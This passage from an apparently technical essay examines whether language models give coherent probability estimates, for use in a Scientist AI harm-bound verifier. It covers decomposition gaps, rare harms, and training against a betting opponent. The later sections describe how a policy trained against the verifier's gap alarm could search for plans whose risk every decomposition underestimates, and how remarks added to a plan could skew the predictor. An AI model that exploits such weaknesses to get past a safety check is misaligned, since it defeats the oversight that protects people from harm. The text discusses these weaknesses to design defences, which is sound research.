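The four approaches make different assumptions about how predictors err. For example, a margin is practical only if the gaps between answers are small, and averaging removes the gaps only if they are random. Researchers have tested these assumptions on existing language models, but none of those models were trained the way Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI.

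### How far the answers disagree

Potash wrote short problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how often each source was right in the past. The model gives the probability that the plant will close. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that one newspaper is careful, the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, and a coherent model's answers should satisfy the same relation.

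Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own decomposition ranged from 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The gaps almost disappeared on simple problems that stated every number. They were largest on problems where the records used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims. Haiku's average gap on those problems was 0.80 log-odds. A question about a real harm would probably be more like those problems than the simple ones.

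Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about stock returns. In their basic test, they asked a model about 14 events for one stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. The models' forecasting accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

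GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when asked about joint events. When the researchers added events involving two stocks at once, the profit rose by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test. Adding events never lowers the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size, and the profit was still higher when the joint events added up to one of the single events. This matters for harm bounds because a harm can be a joint event, as the gas company's is.

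Older models failed even simple checks. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). No model was fully coherent, but the larger ones came closer. Paleka and colleagues later applied ten checks to models' forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the pairs built from prediction-market questions.

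By contrast, all seven of Potash's models usually gave probabilities for the possible hidden states that added up to within about 0.02 of 1. But a model that passes a familiar check can still fail others. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the rule for "A and B" on at most 10 percent of items, but 28 to 33 percent of their answers moved the wrong way on a test of how probability should change with the size of a cause.

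### Rare harms

These studies don't show how incoherent models are about rare harms. Potash used only problems whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and treated every answer below 0.01 as 0.01. The results therefore don't distinguish between answers below 1 percent, the threshold that the gas company's verifier uses. When Potash lowered this floor to 0.001, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the most answers of exactly 0 or 1, rose from 0.26 to 0.37. No other model's average gap rose by more than 0.014.

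A margin's usefulness depends on how the gaps change as probabilities shrink. If GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap stays at 0.08 log-odds, an answer of 1 percent would typically conflict with one of about 1.08 percent, and a small margin could cover the difference. If the gap stays at 1.5 percentage points, the margin would have to exceed the threshold, and the verifier would block everything.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models' probabilities are more coherent when the models are more confident. *Beyond Calibration* compared models' probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X", which should sum to 1. Jev's sum was off by 0.142 on average when it was unsure, but by only 0.018 when its answer was close to 0 or 1. The gap also shrank in log-odds, from 0.64 to 0.24. *Beyond Calibration* also tested Qwen3.8-27B, using the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first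 word of its reply. Its gap in log-odds was largest, at 2.64, when it was most confident.

Some models can't express a small risk. Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places, and all 4,320 of its yes-or-no answers in that study were between 0.01 and 0.99. If its answers always stay in that range, Jev in effect rounds every risk below 1 percent up to 1 percent. When Qwen had to write down its probabilities, it used only eight different values, and 70 percent of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

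The usual tests are also too coarse. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) checks 21 open decision models against 50 laws of probability and choice, and a model passes a test if its answers are within 0.05 of satisfying the law. The gas company's figures of 0.008 and 0.020 would pass. Even GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.002 is ten times the slack per part that a fifty-part union bound allows at a threshold of 1 percent.

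Like BEAVER's bounds, newer research on rare events mostly concerns the texts a model produces rather than events in the world. For example, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often a model produces a particular harmful output, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its scoring rules for very small probabilities could still be useful in a test of stated risks.

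Such a test could extend Potash's method to faults with correct probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.01. The models would output enough decimal places to express probabilities this small, and the researchers would compare the log-odds from several decompositions of each fault. Gaps of around 0.1 would suggest that training with a relative margin is practical. An explicit joint distribution would look better if the gaps were 1 or more, at least for hazards that engineers can list.

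### What averaging removes

A gap can appear because a model's answers are unstable or because its judgments really conflict. Potash separated these causes by asking some questions in three wordings. Suppose the gaps for one question are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. They average zero, so the model is unstable but not consistently incoherent. If the gaps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, they average 0.4, and further rewording probably won't remove the conflict.

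Rewording noise is the standard deviation of the gap across wordings of the same question. Persistent incoherence is the typical size of the gap that would remain after averaging over many wordings. Potash estimates it by squaring each question's average gap over three wordings, averaging those squares over all questions, subtracting a third of the noise variance and taking the square root. The subtraction corrects for the noise left in an average of only three wordings.

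| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 |

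All figures are in log-odds, and a positive lean means direct answers tend to be higher than decompositions. Persistent incoherence can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps and is calculated from a smaller set of questions.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's more. With one wording, the typical gap from noise and the persistent part together is 0.54 for GLM and 0.57 for Gemini. If the noise is independent between wordings, averaging ten wordings would reduce these to 0.20 and 0.32. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons. The persistent part is clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

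Asking the same question again helps even less. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 percent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions the same way all five times. Jev's answers vary a little, but its negation errors are about five times as large as this variation would produce. Averaging two rounds of answers reduced the errors only from 0.064 to 0.063.

Longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent in Potash's study either. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000. When the same model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

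Andrews and Sarkar added short, irrelevant remarks to their questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Most of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A policy could include similar remarks in its plan, so developers who fix the decomposition in advance also need to control what else the predictor reads.

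How much a verifier would gain by averaging over decompositions depends on how correlated the decompositions' errors are. Potash's one or two decompositions per question are too few to measure this correlation. Researchers could measure it by asking a model for several hundred decompositions of each event.

### Which way the errors lean

Potash found that Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than its decompositions, while Gemini's tend to be lower. A verifier that always decomposes would therefore usually get a lower risk estimate from Haiku than if it asked directly, and a higher one from Gemini. Potash did not find a constant difference that developers could correct for.

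For every model except GLM, the average lean accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence. The rest varies from question to question, so a fixed correction would leave most of the incoherence in place.

Whether the probabilities add up to more or less than 1 can also depend on how researchers extract them from the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen's probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 0.74 on average when the researchers read them from the first word of the reply, and to 1.05 when Qwen wrote them out. With the first method, Qwen rejected both the label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

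The older models in Zhu and Griffiths's study showed a more regular pattern, which also appears in people. Sums with more added probabilities than subtracted ones tended to be above zero, and the excess grew with the number of extra terms. This would happen if every answer leaned towards one half. Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, in which a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens and combines the result with a prior centred on one half.

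A bias of this kind can make a direct estimate of a risk too high and an estimate from a long chain of steps too low. Suppose each of a model's answers equals 0.9 times the correct probability plus 0.05, and a disaster requires ten steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given the steps before it. The correct risk is 2.8 percent. The model's direct answer would be 7.5 percent, but multiplying its answers for the ten steps would give 0.68¹⁰, or 2.1 percent.

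These results count against universal rules such as "always decompose". A fixed procedure may still be the best way to prevent the optimizer from choosing the decomposition, but developers would have to test it on harm questions for each model, and again when the model changes.

### Whether the decomposition is more accurate

The models Potash tested were usually no more accurate when they decomposed a question. Depending on the model, the decomposition was closer to the correct probability than the direct answer in 39 to 49 percent of comparisons. Decomposing reduced the average error only for GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok and Gemini, by at most 0.07 log-odds. With two hidden states, a decomposition combines four answers, each with its own error. On the problems described in words, those answers were about as inaccurate as the direct ones.

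When the two figures differed by more than 0.5 log-odds, the decomposition was closer to the truth in 64 percent of cases for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku.

Decomposition did catch one type of mistake that matters for the Scientist AI guardrail, which has to predict the effects of an intervention. One problem described 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged most of the older line's batteries slowly. DeepSeek had to give the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. It answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. But the older line's batteries also did better at that speed, so this rate was too high. Combining DeepSeek's own answers for the two lines gave the correct figure, 0.605.

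The results don't justify trusting an averaged answer more than a direct one in today's models. Bengio and colleagues expect averaging to help in a system whose Predictor trains on latent statements and whose Explainer learns which ones to propose. Potash instead chose the hidden variables in advance. Until someone trains such a system and compares both kinds of answer with known probabilities, it is safer to treat each as a constraint than to discard one.

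### Large gaps as an alarm

The gap between a direct answer and a decomposition is more useful as a warning. In all seven models, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. When the gap exceeded 0.5 log-odds, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gap can't be larger than the combined errors of the two estimates.

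A verifier can calculate the gap without knowing the correct probability. The gas company's direct answer of 0.015 and leak-first figure of 0.008 are 0.64 log-odds apart, so an alarm set at 0.5 would go off. In Potash's 130 comparisons, the same alarm would have gone off twice for GPT-6.1 Sol and 32 times for Haiku.

Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds. For a rare harm, errors of that size would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.

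Comparisons between models also link coherence to accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar ranked models by coherence and by forecasting accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that some coherence checks predict accuracy much better than others. Across models, chain-rule errors had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting errors on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

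Coherence alone is a poor test of quality, though. Feng also tested a program that ignores its input and gives every available answer the same probability. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models, which scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Yet it answered only 39.8 percent of the questions correctly.

The alarm may also stop working once a policy is trained against it. A policy with access to the two decompositions that the alarm compares can search for plans whose risk both decompositions underestimate. Developers could withhold some decompositions from training and use them only for checking. An experiment could train a policy against the others and count how many underestimated risks the withheld ones still catch.

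### Asking everything at once

Language models can be much more coherent when asked related questions together. The guaranteed profit available from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities fell almost to zero when a single query contained all 14 events. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that stronger models are mostly coherent within a conversation but often violate the rules of probability across conversations.

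*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that a model that sees all the options can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up, so their agreement is weak evidence about its separate judgments.

Decision models don't seem to do this. Jev's average negation error was 0.064 whether it received the questions one at a time or ten in one request. In *JevBench*, the other questions in a request made little difference to the answers of 19 of the 21 models.

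Scientist AI's Predictor is stateless, so it can't use this easy route to coherence. Developers who want an explicit joint distribution could, by asking a language model for a whole table of probabilities in one query and storing the result. This would work only for a few events, because each added event doubles the table's length. Researchers would also need to check whether such tables are as accurate as separate answers, using events of known probability.

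### Training against a betting opponent

Standard ways to improve a model's confidence estimates don't make them coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that methods that reduced calibration error left logical violations unchanged. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time. Training on human feedback made the estimates more useful but didn't make them coherent.

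Dragonevskiy had more success by training for coherence directly. He trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions while an opponent bet against its probabilities, and added the opponent's guaranteed profit to the training loss. The opponent could exploit conflicts between a statement and its negation, or between answers to the same statement in a Russian and an English format.

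In the first experiment, the median profit from negations was 0.003 on new content, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the factual questions. But two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one where the model answered 0.5 to everything and one where its answers were extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. The second kind would be worse for a verifier, because a serious harm could get a probability near zero in every decomposition.

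Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate answers to statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs with the penalty and the opponent, the median profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without either, and the average profit from the two formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on new facts was similar, at 85 percent compared with 83 percent. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The penalty alone reduced the negation errors by more than half, but reducing the conflicts between formats required the opponent.

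The opponent can also be a learned model. In another experiment, a small network chose among four bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that couldn't, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on the real bets, up from about half. The model that trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against the exact calculation. This is encouraging for free text, where nobody can list every possible conflict in advance.

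The improvement only partly carried over to other logical patterns. After the training with the accuracy penalty, the models were more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as "A is larger than B, B is larger than C", although they had never trained on this pattern. In the first experiment, however, their errors on "A and B", which is the form of the gas company's harm event, stayed about the same as before training.

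Results for larger models were mixed. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training reduced the median profit from negations from 0.118 to almost zero and the average profit from the two formats from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed on factual questions, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Two other settings produced four stable runs, which suggests developers will have to adjust the training for each model size.

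An overconfident model can also have a low profit, because answers close to 0 or 1 satisfy many checks automatically. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of 0.0001 on the main test, and nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. On questions about which of two mountains was higher, its median profit was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5, because its confident answers changed with the form of the question. A predictor like this could give a rare harm a probability of zero because it lacks the information to estimate it.

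These experiments show that training can remove incoherence on the patterns it covers, which supports the plan to train a predictor and add a margin. They don't yet show that the remaining errors are small enough for a harm bound. A stronger test would train a model on short checks, then search long decompositions of rare harms with known probabilities for the lowest bound. A modest margin might be enough if that bound stayed close to the known probability. If the search still found bounds far below it, developers would also have to restrict the search.
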